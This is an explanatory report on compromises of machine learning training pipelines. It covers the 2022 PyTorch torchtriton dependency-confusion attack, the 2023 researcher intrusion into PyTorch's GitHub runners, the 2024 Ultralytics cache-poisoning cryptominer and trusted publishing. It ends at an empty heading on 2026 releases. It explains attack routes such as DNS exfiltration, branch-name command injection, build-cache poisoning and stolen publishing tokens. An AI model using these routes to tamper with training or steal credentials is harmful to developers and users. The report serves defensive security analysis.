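# Documented compromises of machine learning training code, dependencies and data stores

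## What a training pipeline is made of, and what counts as a compromise

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which computers adjust by working through example data. The training pipeline is the code, packages, data stores, machines and services that turn raw data into finished weights. Much of it comes from outside the organisation that trains the model. Web archives supply text, volunteers maintain software libraries, cloud companies rent out computers, and other firms host the finished files. Whoever gains control of one of these parts may be able to copy the data, use the machines or change the model.

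Outsiders and at least one insider have repeatedly reached parts of training pipelines since 2022, but the cases differ widely in what they prove. Microsoft left a storage link open for three years. In another case, attackers used a stolen credential to publish malicious software under a trusted name. Both cases are relevant to pipeline security, but only the second shows that someone gained access.

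### One model, from web pages to weights

*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a training pipeline in unusual detail. Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the supercomputing centre CSCS built two open models that take in text, images and audio. The larger has 70 billion weights. Its training continued from the weights of an earlier model, Apertus 1.0, so it inherited whatever the earlier pipeline had put into them.

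The work begins with fetching data. Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses, so the download program had to visit many domains, and whoever controls a domain at the time decides what file comes back. Some of the addresses were on security blacklists. Early downloads set off the centre's alarms, and repeated attempts led internet providers to blacklist an outbound address that the whole supercomputer shared. Xu and colleagues paused and built a proxy, a relay for all download traffic, which loads fresh lists of known malicious addresses before each run and refuses to fetch from them. In its first production run, it blocked fewer than 0.01% of candidate downloads. The proxy checks only where a file comes from. For the contents of image and audio data, the team relies on the people who assembled the datasets.

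Raw data then needs cleaning. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, gives the fuller account of this step for text. The team started with 104 snapshots from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, containing 252.6 billion documents. Filtering rules cut that to 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates cut it to 9.7 billion. People can't read documents at that scale, so small classifier programs sort them by language, topic and quality, and Google's Gemma models flag PDFs that contain private information. Someone who could edit a filter's threshold or replace a classifier file could change which documents end up in the training data without editing any of them.

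Other models generated some of the later data, including reasoning examples that the Olmo team produced with OpenAI's systems. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports about 4.9 million processor-hours of synthetic data generation for Olmo 3 on Frontier, a separate supercomputer. So one model's pipeline can include another company's model and another site's machines, each with its own administrators.

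All these steps run on packages, which are bundles of ready-made code. A package that another program needs is called a dependency, and an installer usually fetches it automatically, along with its own dependencies. Python programmers get most of their dependencies from the Python Package Index (PyPI), where anyone with an account can publish. An organisation can also run its own index. If both indexes hold a package with the same name, the installer may fetch the wrong one. In December 2022, installers fetched a counterfeit package from PyPI instead of the real one from the index run by PyTorch, a widely used framework for building models.

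Maintainers of large packages seldom upload releases by hand. A build and release system, often called CI/CD, tests each change, builds the package and publishes it. The system needs permission to publish, so anyone who controls it has nearly full control of the package.

The permission is often an access token, a string that gives whoever holds it certain rights without a password. Tokens suit automated work because no person has to be present to log in, but this also means that a thief can use a copied token until it expires or someone revokes it. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces credential-stealing releases of LiteLLM, a package for calling language models, to an exposed token.

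Prepared data must be stored between steps, and many organisations rent cloud storage, which they reach over the internet. The owner can set permissions on a whole store, on single files or on a link, and a link may allow only reading or also writing and deleting. The Apertus team kept its data on the supercomputer's own disks. It converted images and audio once into tokens, the numbered units that a language model processes, and reused them in later runs. An alteration to the token files would have affected every run that used them, and a person would have been unlikely to spot it in the long lists of numbers.

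Training runs on a compute cluster, a group of machines that a scheduler manages as one pool, giving each job a share. The 70-billion-parameter model was trained on 512 nodes of Alps, a supercomputer that unrelated research projects also use. Its scheduler is Slurm. Other clusters use Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines. Ray, an open-source framework that spreads Python and machine learning work over many machines, can run on top of either. It runs on Slurm in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) and on Kubernetes in the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026).

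The Apertus jobs ran in containers, which package a program together with its libraries. The team started from Nvidia's container images, held libraries at specific versions where needed and added its own patches. Staged upgrades also changed the cluster's operating system and graphics drivers during the project. The project's engineers, the supercomputing centre's administrators, Nvidia and the maintainers of each library could therefore all alter the software while the project was running.

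During training, the program saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and the optimiser's working state. Each takes up about 1.2 terabytes for the large model. Xu and colleagues logged 65 segments in the longest stage of the large run, which was split up because scheduling windows closed or something failed. A run that stops has to resume from a saved checkpoint, so anyone able to overwrite the checkpoint folder between two segments could have made the next one start from altered weights.

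After this comes reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a checking program scores them, and the scores are used to adjust the weights further. For programming tasks, the checker has to run code that the model has just written. The Apertus team ran this code on a separate Kubernetes cluster, partly to isolate it from the training machines. Other teams separated the two for performance. Ettinger and colleagues sent the code to Amazon's cloud so that checking would not hold up the trainer or exhaust local memory, and the *Mellum2 Technical Report* says that a separate checking cluster avoids competition for processors. Separation introduced for speed also protects the trainer, but engineers may remove it if that would make training faster.

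The Apertus team uploaded the finished weights to Hugging Face, the main public repository for models and datasets. Each release candidate first passed roughly 65 automated checks for things such as prompt format, repetitive output and tool calls. These checks catch a broken model but would not necessarily catch one that someone had carefully altered. Uploading requires another credential, a token with write permission. The team kept its training logs on another service, the experiment tracker Weights & Biases.

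### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security practitioners sort harm into failures of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality fails when someone gains access to information without permission, for instance by copying unreleased weights from a checkpoint store. Integrity fails when someone makes unauthorized changes. A person who rewrote the checking program so that wrong answers scored as right would damage the model's integrity, even if they never opened a data file. Availability fails when legitimate users cannot use their systems, which can happen without an attacker. For example, the blacklisting of the shared address at CSCS threatened internet access for every project on the machine.

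An outage can corrupt a model's weights. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* describes a gateway that distinguishes scores missing because the model's answer made no sense from scores missing because the checker was temporarily down. If the trainer recorded both as failed answers, it would update the weights using false scores whenever the checker was down.

The three headings also affect how compromises are counted. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, Verizon's 2025 survey of data breaches counts an event as an incident if it compromises any of the three, but as a breach only if data is confirmed to have been disclosed to an unauthorised party. An intruder who poisoned a training set and copied nothing would therefore have caused an incident but no breach.

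### Threat models and trust boundaries

A threat model is a structured account of what a system must protect, from whom, and by which routes it could be attacked. A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass from a less trusted party to a more trusted one and should be checked. In a simplified drawing of the Apertus pipeline, square brackets can mark the boundaries:

- public web → [download proxy] → data store → training cluster
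- package index → [fixed versions] → container → training cluster
- model-written code → [separate cluster] → score → training cluster
- upload request → [access token] → model repository → users

In the top line, the asset is the training data, the potential attacker is the owner of a web domain, and the route is a downloaded file. The proxy blocks only domains that have already been reported, so an owner with a clean record gets through. Whoever writes the threat model must either add a check on the file's contents or knowingly accept the risk. For packages, the potential attacker is anyone who can publish a new version. Pinning versions prevents a malicious release from being installed unnoticed, but it doesn't help if the pinned version was already malicious, and the protection lapses whenever an engineer updates.

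The arrows without brackets matter as much as those with them. The drawing shows no check between the data store and the training cluster because both belong to the same project. That connection therefore relies on everyone who can write to the store being honest and on nobody having stolen their credentials.

### Four kinds of evidence

Security writers often use "vulnerability", "exposure" and "compromise" interchangeably, so sorting real cases requires narrower definitions. Even the standard glossaries overlap. NIST, the US standards institute, defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a threat source could exploit, but also lists a definition that begins "a security exposure". Its entry for *Exposure* defines the word differently, as the extent to which an organisation is subject to a risk.

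**A vulnerability** is a flaw in software, configuration or procedure. Publicly known software flaws usually receive a number in the CVE system, and a CVE record needs little more than a description and one public reference. The record is evidence that an attacker who reached an affected system could exploit the flaw, but not that any training pipeline ran the flawed version or left it within an attacker's reach.

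**An exposure** is a state in which outsiders could have read or changed something, whether or not anyone did. Claims of exposure are firmer because they concern a particular system on particular dates. A read-only link supports a claim about confidentiality only, while a link that allowed writing supports one about integrity too. Only access logs can establish whether anyone used the link, so if the owner kept none, the answer may never be known.

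In **a research demonstration**, somebody carries out the attack to show that it works. A laboratory demonstration shows that the method is sound, while one on a live system shows that the real defences failed that day, which is much better evidence of risk than a theoretical flaw. It still does not show whether an attacker had found the same route. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets out how the US cybersecurity agency decides that attackers are actively using a flaw, and it accordingly does not count scanning, security research or proof-of-concept code as active use.

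**A malicious compromise** is the only one of the four that shows hostile action. CISA calls a flaw actively exploited when there is reliable evidence that someone ran malicious code on a system without the owner's permission. It also counts failed attempts and attacks on honeypots, which are decoy machines that defenders set up to attract intruders. A flaw's listing in CISA's catalogue therefore means that attackers have tried to use it, but not that any model developer lost anything.

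Confirming an intrusion does not establish what the intruder copied or changed, which requires separate evidence. After the July 2026 intrusion, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported "no evidence of tampering" with public models and datasets, but said the company had verified its container images and published packages as clean. The second statement is stronger because it reports the result of a check, while the first could be true either because investigators looked thoroughly or because there were few traces to find.

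Intent can be hard to establish. CISA's *Explore Terms* glossary describes an attacker as a party acting with malicious intent, but the person behind the counterfeit PyTorch package, which collected files from the machines that ran it, denied any such intent and claimed to have deleted the data, according to the security company Wiz (2022). It is easier to judge whether the machines' owners had given permission. They had not, so the event was a compromise regardless of intent.

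| Date | Case | Component reached | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–2023 | Microsoft storage link | Cloud storage | Exposure |
| December 2022 | PyTorch nightly builds | Dependency on a package index | Compromise; malicious intent denied |
| 2023 | PyTorch build and release | Build and release system | Research demonstration |
| 2023 | Leaked Hugging Face tokens | Access tokens | Exposure |
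| 2023–2026 | Ray clusters | Compute clusters | Vulnerability, exposure and malicious compromise |
| 2024 | Hugging Face Spaces | Credentials of hosted applications | Compromise; extent uncertain |
| 2024 | ByteDance | Training jobs | Malicious compromise by an insider |
| December 2024 | Ultralytics | Build and release system | Malicious compromise |
| 2026 | LiteLLM, PyTorch Lightning, Mistral client | Published packages | Malicious compromise |
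| July 2026 | Hugging Face | Dataset-processing machine, then internal clusters | Malicious compromise |
| Various years | Notebooks, experiment trackers, dashboards | Web interfaces to training systems | Exposure; malicious compromise in some cases |

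## PyTorch nightly builds, December 2022

In the last week of December 2022, people who installed the newest nightly (test) build of PyTorch on Linux could also receive a program that copied their login keys and sent them to an attacker. The attacker had published a package on PyPI under a name that PyTorch used but had never registered there. pip, the standard Python installer, chose that package over the real one. The attacker did not break into PyTorch's servers or, as in some later cases, go through a project's release system.

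### An unclaimed name

Ducklin explains in *PyTorch*, an analysis for the security company Sophos, that a nightly build is the newest version of a program, which a project's servers typically compile at the end of each working day. The attack did not affect the stable releases, which most people use. Those who install nightlies tend to be developers of PyTorch itself or of software built on it, and Ducklin pointed out that they may hold keys to their employers' build, test and production servers.

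At the end of 2022, the nightlies previewed PyTorch 2.0, which could translate parts of a model into faster code for graphics processors. This required Triton, which Anaconda's *torchtriton* page describes as a language and compiler for custom deep learning operations. PyTorch built its own copy, named the package torchtriton and served it from its own index at download.pytorch.org. The file was too large for PyPI, according to adamcysec's *PyTorch Dependency Confusion Attack*. Other dependencies still came from PyPI, so the official instructions for nightlies had users search both indexes. Nobody had claimed the name torchtriton on PyPI, according to *PEP 708* (2023), a Python standard that Stufft proposed after the incident.

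Security researchers call this kind of attack dependency confusion. A commenter in ivan_z2000's *Compromised PyTorch-nightly dependency chain between December 25th* (2023), a Hacker News thread, recalled that Alex Birsan had described the method in February 2021 and collected rewards from Apple, Microsoft, PayPal and others.

### How pip chooses between two indexes

PyTorch's advisory (2022) says that "the PyPI index takes precedence". The pip documentation contradicts this: "There is no priority in the locations that are searched."

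Stufft describes how pip chooses a file. It first lists every file with the requested name on every index the user has configured. If the user has supplied approved hashes (fingerprints of file contents), pip drops any file that does not match. It then drops files for other platforms or other versions of Python. Finally, it picks the best match from the remaining files, generally the highest version number the request allows, regardless of which index the file came from.

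Safety's *PyPi* (2023), an entry in a commercial vulnerability database, lists the counterfeit package as version 3.0.0. Genuine builds in PyTorch's channel for conda, a different installer, include several numbered 2.0.0 followed by a code. If PyTorch's pip index used the same numbering that December, pip installed the counterfeit from PyPI because its version number was higher. Had the uploader numbered it 1.0.0, pip would have installed the genuine package, even though it also checked PyPI. When two indexes offer exactly the same version, pip's maintainers assume that the files are interchangeable.

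PyTorch described what happened to its users but not the rule that caused it. The difference matters little in practice, because anyone who publishes on PyPI chooses the version number and can always choose a higher one.

The rule was already publicly known. *CVE-2018-20225*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes it for all versions of pip. The entry is labelled "disputed", and adamcysec traces the argument over whether this is a flaw or the intended design back to February 2018. By January 2023, pip's maintainers were also warning in its documentation against adding a second index for packages that PyPI lacks, as another commenter in ivan_z2000's thread pointed out. PyTorch's instructions for nightlies told users to add such an index.

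### 21 to 31 December

Ducklin reports that the domain that received the stolen data was registered on 21 December. PyTorch gives the period of risk as 25 to 30 December but does not say at what hour it began. The uploader later claimed to have reported the problem to Facebook on 29 December, offered it the package and received no reply. Facebook's parent company, Meta, had created PyTorch but had recently handed it to the Linux Foundation, so the report may have gone to people who no longer ran the project.

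PyTorch's maintainers learned of the package at about 16:40 GMT on Friday 30 December, but did not say who told them. A change deleting torchtriton from the source code followed at 22:49 GMT, according to a user in the PyTorch forum thread *Compromised PyTorch-nightly dependency chain between December 25th and December 30th, 2022*. The public advisory came out the next day.

According to Ducklin, PyPI served a harmless empty package instead of the malicious one after 08:38 GMT on 30 December, eight hours before PyTorch's maintainers say they learned of the compromise. Someone else, possibly the uploader, may have made the swap. Or 08:38 may be California time mislabelled as GMT, since the maintainers' time of 16:40 GMT is 08:40 in California. The time when PyPI stopped serving the malicious package is therefore uncertain by at least eight hours.

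### What the program took

According to adamcysec, the package contained a copy of PyTorch's real torchtriton with one extra program file, so users would have had no broken feature to investigate. The extra program ran only when other code loaded the triton package, not during installation. PyTorch said its framework did not load triton by default, though users in its forum were still asking whether loading PyTorch itself would be enough to start the program. People who had installed a nightly build to try the new compiler were the most likely to trigger it.

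Once running, the program collected the machine's name, the user's name, the working folder and the addresses of the machine's name servers. These details help identify a computer and its owner. It also sent more valuable data, including all the environment variables, which are settings that programs receive when they start and which often include access tokens for cloud services. It sent the contents of the folder where users keep SSH keys, which let them log in to other machines without a password. It also sent users' settings for the version-control system Git, the machine's list of user accounts and the first 1,000 files in the home directory.

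The malware could upload only files smaller than 99,999 bytes. That would have excluded the weights of almost any useful model and most datasets, but not a configuration file or a short training script. Dark Reading's *Cyberattackers Torch Python Machine Learning Project* lists password hashes among the stolen data. That appears to be a mistake because, as Ducklin notes, the account list contains neither passwords nor their hashes.

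The program sent the data out through the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns a site's name into a network address. It compressed and scrambled the data, converted it to letters and digits, cut the result into pieces and looked up made-up server names containing those pieces. All the names ended in a domain that the uploader apparently controlled, so the lookups delivered the data. Networks that strictly filter ordinary uploads sometimes let DNS traffic pass unfiltered. PyTorch called the lookups encrypted, but Ducklin found the key inside the program, so anyone who had recorded the traffic could decode it.

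### Who was affected

Edge Infrastructure Review's *Machine learning framework PyTorch faces supply chain attack over the holiday season* gives the most exact count, 2,386 downloads. iTnews' *Python's PyPI registry suffers another supply-chain attack* cites the security company Snyk for a figure of just over 2,700 a week. Both figures probably reflect the same downloads, since 2,386 in six days is about 2,800 a week.

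The number of computers that ran the program is unknown, and download counts are a poor measure of it. They can overstate it because an automated test system may fetch the same package many times a day, security companies fetch new packages to scan them, and some people who installed this one never loaded Triton. An organisation that keeps its own copies of packages could also have passed a single download on to many machines.

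None of these accounts names an organisation that lost data, and none reports a changed model, dataset or training run. All the functions PyTorch lists for the program read or send data. However, someone could have used a stolen SSH key to log in to a training server weeks later, and the session would have looked like the owner's. It is not known whether anyone did this.

The uploader could, in principle, have used the same access to do more harm by changing what models compute during training, because Triton compiles code that carries out a model's arithmetic. The attack replaced code on the machines that installed the package, so it compromised the integrity of their software, but there is no evidence that it compromised the integrity of any model.

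### The uploader's account

The uploader stated on the package's PyPI page that it was not the real torchtriton and that its purpose was "to discover dependency confusion vulnerabilities". According to a notice on the receiving domain, the script sent "metadata about the host", which its author would delete after identifying and alerting vulnerable companies. On 1 January 2023 the uploader apologised in a statement to the news site BleepingComputer, reprinted in SC Media's *Popular machine learning framework PyTorch compromised with malicious dependency*. The uploader said that machine names and user names had often been too little to identify a victim in earlier research, so this program collected more. The uploader also claimed to have filed reports with other affected companies through HackerOne, a platform that pays for such findings, and to have deleted all the data.

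Some of this is plausible. A thief has little reason to label a package as fake, and companies had paid Birsan for similar discoveries. Git settings usually include a name and email address, which would help identify a victim, but a private SSH key adds almost nothing to that. It is also hard to see why anyone would need a thousand files from a home directory. The notice on the domain mentioned only metadata, but the program sent file contents.

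TechRadar's *PyTorch hit by severe security compromise* reports that the package used known techniques to avoid detection in virtual machines, which analysts use to study suspicious software, and that its author had obscured the code. Neither measure would help a researcher warn anyone. The only evidence of the deletion is the uploader's word, and the uploader could not have deleted any copies that third parties made of the badly protected traffic.

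Security professionals disagreed at the time about how to judge the incident. Yotam Perkal of Rezilion told SC Media that it was not malicious, because the uploader had reported it before publication, but that it crossed the ethical limits of research. Tzachi Zornstain of Checkmarx wrote that claiming to be a researcher does not give anyone permission for malicious activity. Some experts dismissed PyTorch's advisory as a false alarm, but Ducklin replied that the program deliberately stole data. The uploader may well have been seeking bounties, but the program took far more data than a bounty report required.

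### The repair, and pip since then

PyTorch withdrew every nightly package that depended on torchtriton, renamed the dependency pytorch-triton, and registered an empty package on PyPI to reserve the new name. It asked PyPI's security team to delete the malicious torchtriton package and hand over the old name. It told users to uninstall the affected packages and clear pip's cache, which might still contain a copy of the malicious package.

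The placeholder for pytorch-triton on PyPI has the version number 0.0.1, according to adamcysec. Pip therefore chooses any genuine build over it, and nobody else can publish a higher version under that name while PyTorch holds it. This fix works only because pip prefers the higher version. If PyPI really took precedence, everyone who installed a nightly build would have received the empty placeholder. The fix also protects only one name, so a project has to reserve the name of each new dependency before somebody else does.

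PyTorch later relied less on mixing package indexes. In the forum thread *Pytorch release 2.0*, developers gave instructions for installing the version 2.0 test builds that pointed pip at PyTorch's index alone. A later change, *Do not use `--extra-index-url` in testing wheels*, made PyTorch's test scripts do the same, though its stated purpose was to catch faulty releases.

As of May 2026, pip's documentation still described the rule that led pip to install the counterfeit package. Brabban confirmed this behavior in *How to get pwned with --extra-index-url*, using test packages in which pip took the higher version from PyPI.

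Under Stufft's proposal of February 2023, an installer that found one name on several remote indexes would by default have stopped with an error, unless the indexes' operators or the project's owners had declared that the copies belonged together. The proposal was provisionally accepted on condition that PyPI, a second index and pip all implemented it, but only PyPI did. A PyPI administrator counted 880 entries in the new field, of which 13 pointed to another index; most of the rest linked to source code. Installers and indexes each had little or nothing to gain from the feature unless the other used it too. Moore (2026) rejected the standard after three years, in *Proposal*, the discussion in which the administrator's figures appeared.

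Unlike pip, the newer installer uv ranks indexes by priority. uv's *tweak the order of index priority* gives dependency confusion as a reason for not copying pip, whose method uv's developers call "unsafe-best-match". Python Enhancement Proposals' *PEP 766* argues, however, that the danger comes from adding an untrustworthy index rather than from the method itself. Moore wrote that pip planned to adopt index priority too. Another participant objected that each user would still have to configure it, whereas Stufft's scheme could have protected people who did nothing.

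In 2022, pip could already check packages against a list of approved hashes, and a list made before 25 December would have blocked the counterfeit package. But hashes, like pinned versions, go out of date with each update, so nightly builds need a new list every day.

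## Build and release systems: PyTorch in 2023 and Ultralytics in 2024

In 2023 two security researchers, John Stawinski and Adnan Khan, got into PyTorch's release system, which the counterfeit torchtriton upload had not involved. They reported the route to Meta, which pays for such reports. In December 2024 an attacker got into the release system of Ultralytics, the company behind the YOLO image-recognition models, and used it to publish software that mined cryptocurrency on users' machines. Both projects kept their code on GitHub, and each time the intruders got in through a pull request, a proposed code change that anyone with a GitHub account can submit.

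### A corrected typo at PyTorch

GitHub Actions is GitHub's build and release service. Projects write workflows, files that list the steps to carry out when something happens, such as the arrival of a pull request. A machine called a runner carries out these steps. GitHub provides runners that start clean and destroys them after each job, but a project can also connect its own machines, known as self-hosted runners. PyTorch, which needs specialised hardware to test much of its code, used self-hosted runners.

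GitHub advises against connecting self-hosted runners to public projects. *One Supply Chain Attack to Rule Them All* (Khan, 2023) explains why. Anyone who submits a pull request can rewrite the workflow that will test it, including the line that chooses the machine. By default, GitHub asks a maintainer to approve the run only if the author has never contributed to the project before. A self-hosted runner with the default setup also keeps its files and background programs from one job to the next. In July 2023, Khan exploited this combination in the GitHub project that builds the images for GitHub's own runners. A one-character correction counted as the earlier contribution. Khan kept access to one machine for five days, and GitHub paid a $20,000 reward.

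PyTorch had the same weaknesses. Stawinski and Khan fixed a typo in a documentation file, and once PyTorch had accepted the fix, they opened a draft pull request with an altered workflow. The workflow installed a second copy of GitHub's runner program, which the researchers controlled, on three PyTorch machines. This copy used the same servers as the legitimate one, so there was no obvious reason for a firewall to block it.

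Access to the machines was useful mainly because of the jobs that ran on them afterwards. GitHub gives each job a temporary access token, and some of PyTorch's jobs received one that allowed changes to the project. The researchers waited for such a job and copied its token. They used it to delete the logs of their own runs and to put Stawinski's name in the title of the PyTorch 2.0.1 release, as proof that they could have added files to the release.

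That token expired when its job ended, but until then it could start other workflows. The researchers planted code in a script that a weekly workflow used, started the workflow on their own branch, and obtained two longer-lived tokens from it. This worked even though the weekly workflow ran on GitHub's clean machines. According to SecurityWeek's *New Class of CI/CD Attacks Could Have Led to PyTorch Supply Chain*, the two tokens gave access to more than 93 repositories, or code stores, in PyTorch's organisation. The researchers used a similar method to get keys to Amazon storage that held PyTorch releases. Stawinski and Khan confirmed that they could write to that storage, but they never learned who downloaded releases from it.

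The researchers did not publish an altered PyTorch. Based on the project's past pull requests, they also believed they could use one stolen token to propose a change to the main code and the other to approve it, but they did not try this. They showed that they controlled the build machines and several publishing credentials, but it remains unknown how far a malicious release would have spread before somebody noticed.

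No one can rule out an earlier intrusion either. Another researcher, Marcus Young, had already run code on a PyTorch runner in 2023 and received $10,000 for reporting it. Stawinski and Khan erased the logs of their own runs, and an attacker could have done the same, so logs with no sign of an intrusion would be weak evidence that none occurred.

### How PyTorch responded

The researchers sent their report to Meta on 9 August 2023. On 16 October Meta replied that it considered the issue mitigated, and the researchers disagreed the same day. In December Meta paid them $5,000, plus 10% for the delay. They thought the obvious fix was to require approval for every run started by an outsider, and complained that PyTorch had added other controls instead.

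PyTorch's *Document CI/CD security philosophy*, published later, requires approval for anyone who is not a member of the project. To limit approvals, PyTorch readily gives regular contributors write access, while separate rules restrict who can merge changes into the main code. Some test machines still keep their state between jobs. PyTorch accepts that an intruder could remain hidden on one of them, so it avoids GitHub's store for project secrets.

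The rules for releases are stricter. Every release build must run on a fresh machine, without files saved from earlier builds. PyTorch keeps the credentials for uploading to PyPI out of GitHub, so publishing requires an extra manual step. It also keeps program files off its GitHub release page, because anyone with write access could overwrite them. PyTorch's *SECURITY.md* for version 2.6.0 sets out the same principles. These are stated policies, however, and Stawinski and Khan had not studied the new arrangements closely enough to say whether they worked.

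Legit Security's *GitHub, PyTorch and More Organizations Found Vulnerable to Self-Hosted Runner Attacks* lists other projects with the same kind of weakness as PyTorch, including TensorFlow (Google's framework for building models) and DeepSpeed (Microsoft's library for training large models).

### A branch name at Ultralytics

Unlike the PyTorch attack, the Ultralytics attack did not require fixing a typo first. Wiz's *Ultralytics AI Library Hacked via GitHub for Cryptomining* reports that a GitHub user called openimbot opened two draft pull requests on 4 December 2024. One of the project's workflows used the pull_request_target trigger, which runs with the main project's permissions instead of the restricted ones that GitHub normally gives to strangers' code. The workflow also inserted the contributor's branch name into a command. The attacker had put another command in the branch name,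 and the runner executed it.

Ultralytics had already fixed a flaw of this type in August 2024, but reintroduced it ten days after publishing the advisory, according to *GitHub Actions security in Python packages* (Nesbitt, 2026).

One workflow handled the pull requests and another published the package. The attacker got from the first to the second through the build cache, which stores files from one build so that later builds don't have to download or compile them again. To poison a cache, an attacker saves altered files under the label that a later build will look for. The later build loads them like any other cached files, and the altered code runs with that build's permissions.

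Khan (2024) had described the method seven months earlier in *The Monsters in Your Build Cache*, after building a tool to find vulnerable workflows. Some of the tool's results looked like false alarms, because the workflows ran strangers' code but held no secrets and could only read the project. Khan found that an attacker could still use such a workflow to reach a more privileged one through the cache. GitHub kept the cache entries of ordinary pull requests separate from those of the main branch. But pull_request_target bypassed this separation until GitHub changed it in June 2026, according to trackr.live's *A Fork PR Poisoned the pnpm Cache Your Release Workflow Trusted*.

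The Ultralytics attacker seems to have added little of their own. GitGuardian's *The Ultralytics Supply Chain Attack* describes the payload as a copy of the example code in the post where Khan warned maintainers. GitGuardian dates the activity around the first pull request to between 19:57 and 20:32. Gooding (2024), in *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning*, reproduces PyPI logs that show the first malicious release at 20:51 UTC. If GitGuardian's times are also in UTC, the attacker needed less than an hour.

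### Four bad releases and two clean ones

Users reported the compromise. Some noticed that the code on PyPI differed from the code on GitHub, and one found the processor running at 100% after an update. The malicious versions downloaded and ran a cryptominer. The team behind ComfyUI, an image-generation program whose popular add-ons use Ultralytics, found that the miner was downloaded only on Mac and Linux, and guessed that the attacker wanted servers more than home computers.

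| Version | Time on PyPI (UTC) | Contents | How it got there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3.41 | 4 December 20:51 to 5 December 09:15 | Cryptominer | Project's release workflow, with a poisoned cache |
| 8.3.42 | 5 December 12:47 to 13:47 | Cryptominer | Project's release workflow, with a poisoned cache |
| 8.3.43 and 8.3.44 | From 5 and 6 December | Clean | Ultralytics |
| 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 | From about 7 December, since removed | Cryptominer | Attacker, with an old access token |

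Version 8.3.42 was meant to fix 8.3.41 but also contained the miner, so people who updated promptly for safety installed it again. Removing 8.3.41 from PyPI had not fixed the workflow that produced it. Glenn Jocher, who runs Ultralytics, then stopped automatic releases, attributed the compromise to code injected into the publishing workflow, and announced that 8.3.43 had resolved the problem, according to TechTarget's *Ultralytics YOLO AI model compromised in supply chain attack*.

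That release was clean, but the attacker could still publish. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) traces the second wave to a PyPI access token that the release workflow could still read and that nobody had revoked. The token may have dated from before Ultralytics adopted a newer publishing method that needs no stored token. It let the attacker upload directly to PyPI without going through GitHub, so repairing the workflow did not prevent the second wave. Khan wrote in the project's public discussion that Ultralytics should assume all its secrets were compromised, and was "shocked" that it had not replaced them all at once.

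Vulnerability scanners may report a slightly different number of compromised releases. *PYSEC-2024-154* (2024), an advisory from PyPA, the group that maintains Python's packaging tools, marks every version from 8.3.41 up to but not including 8.3.47 as affected. That range includes the two clean releases, so PyPI's count of four is more accurate.

Neither PyPI nor Ultralytics reported that the malicious code changed anyone's model or training data. The attacker could have tried to change them, since people load this package to train and run models. William Woodruff, an engineer at the security company Trail of Bits who investigated the case, called Ultralytics "very lucky" that the attacker wanted only to mine cryptocurrency.

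### Trusted publishing and attestations

The newer method is trusted publishing, which replaces the stored token with a check on the workflow's identity:

1. A maintainer registers with PyPI the GitHub repository and workflow file that may publish the package. The maintainer can also name a GitHub environment, a setting that can hold a release until a reviewer approves it.
2. When the workflow runs, GitHub issues it a short-lived signed token that identifies the repository and the workflow.
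3. PyPI compares this token with the registration and, if they match, exchanges it for a temporary upload credential.
4. The workflow uploads the package, and the credential soon expires.

A thief who copies the credential has little time to use it. But the workflow is authorized to obtain the credential (Nesbitt writes that "the workflow's identity is now the credential"), so the method does not protect against someone who controls what happens inside the workflow.

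During the same run, the publishing tool can also create a provenance attestation, a signed statement that ties the exact package file to a workflow and a commit (a saved version of the source code). Sigstore, a public signing service, records the signature in an open log, and PyPI verifies the attestation when it receives the file.

At Ultralytics these records helped investigators separate the two waves. Versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 had valid attestations, which showed that the project's real workflow had published them. The malicious code must therefore have come from the source repository or the build. The attestations named the exact commit, and the repository did not contain the miner, so the code must have entered during the build, where investigators found the poisoned cache. Versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 had no attestations and matched no activity in the repository, which pointed to a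 direct upload with a token. PyPI established from the logs that the workflow had not used a stored token for the first two versions, although Nesbitt writes that it had.

Jocher called the incident a sophisticated attack that "bypassed PyPI provenance signing". Woodruff replied that the signing had worked as designed and that the attacker had used a ready-made script to exploit a well-known weakness. Woodruff had a stake in the question because Trail of Bits helped build the signing system, but the public log of signatures supports his account. Gooding (2024), in *PyPI on Ultralytics Supply Chain Attack*, also calls Jocher's claim unfounded.

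### Why a signed package can still be malicious

A user who checked Ultralytics 8.3.41 would have found a valid signature, the right repository and a commit with no miner in it, yet the package mined cryptocurrency. An attestation proves where a file was built and from which source, but not that nothing else got into the build. Users can read the source and the workflow file, but, as Khan pointed out, people outside the project cannot inspect its cache.

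Checking for attestations could have caught the second wave, since version 8.3.45 lacked the attestation that earlier releases had. But installers did not yet check a new release's provenance against what was expected. Missing attestations were also common, with Gooding reporting that month that only 9% of the 360 most downloaded packages had one for their latest release.

The same weakness caused a larger incident in 2026. Attackers poisoned a cache belonging to TanStack, a family of JavaScript packages, and the project's release job published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages under its own signing identity, according to trackr.live's *GitHub Logs the Workflow Run, Not the Cache Write*.

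In version 8.3.48, Ultralytics split its release process into separate jobs for checking, building, publishing and notifying. This can keep the upload credential away from code that runs during the build. The split alone would not stop a poisoned cache from contaminating the package, which the publishing job would then upload and sign. PyTorch prevents this by banning cached files in release builds, though the ban makes builds much slower. Nesbitt recommends the same ban for every project.

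In May 2026, Nesbitt scanned the workflows of PyPI packages with code on GitHub and found that most projects publishing through GitHub had still not adopted trusted publishing. About 56,000 repositories used the standard publishing tool, and roughly 44,000 of them relied on stored tokens, the kind of credential that thieves had used two months earlier to publish malicious versions of LiteLLM. Nesbitt also counted 1,348 repositories that combined a risky trigger with a cache that a less privileged job could write to. The scan covered only workflow files, not protective settings elsewhere, so the number that an attacker could exploit is probably lower.

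## Credential-stealing releases of LiteLLM, PyTorch Lightning and the Mistral client in 2026

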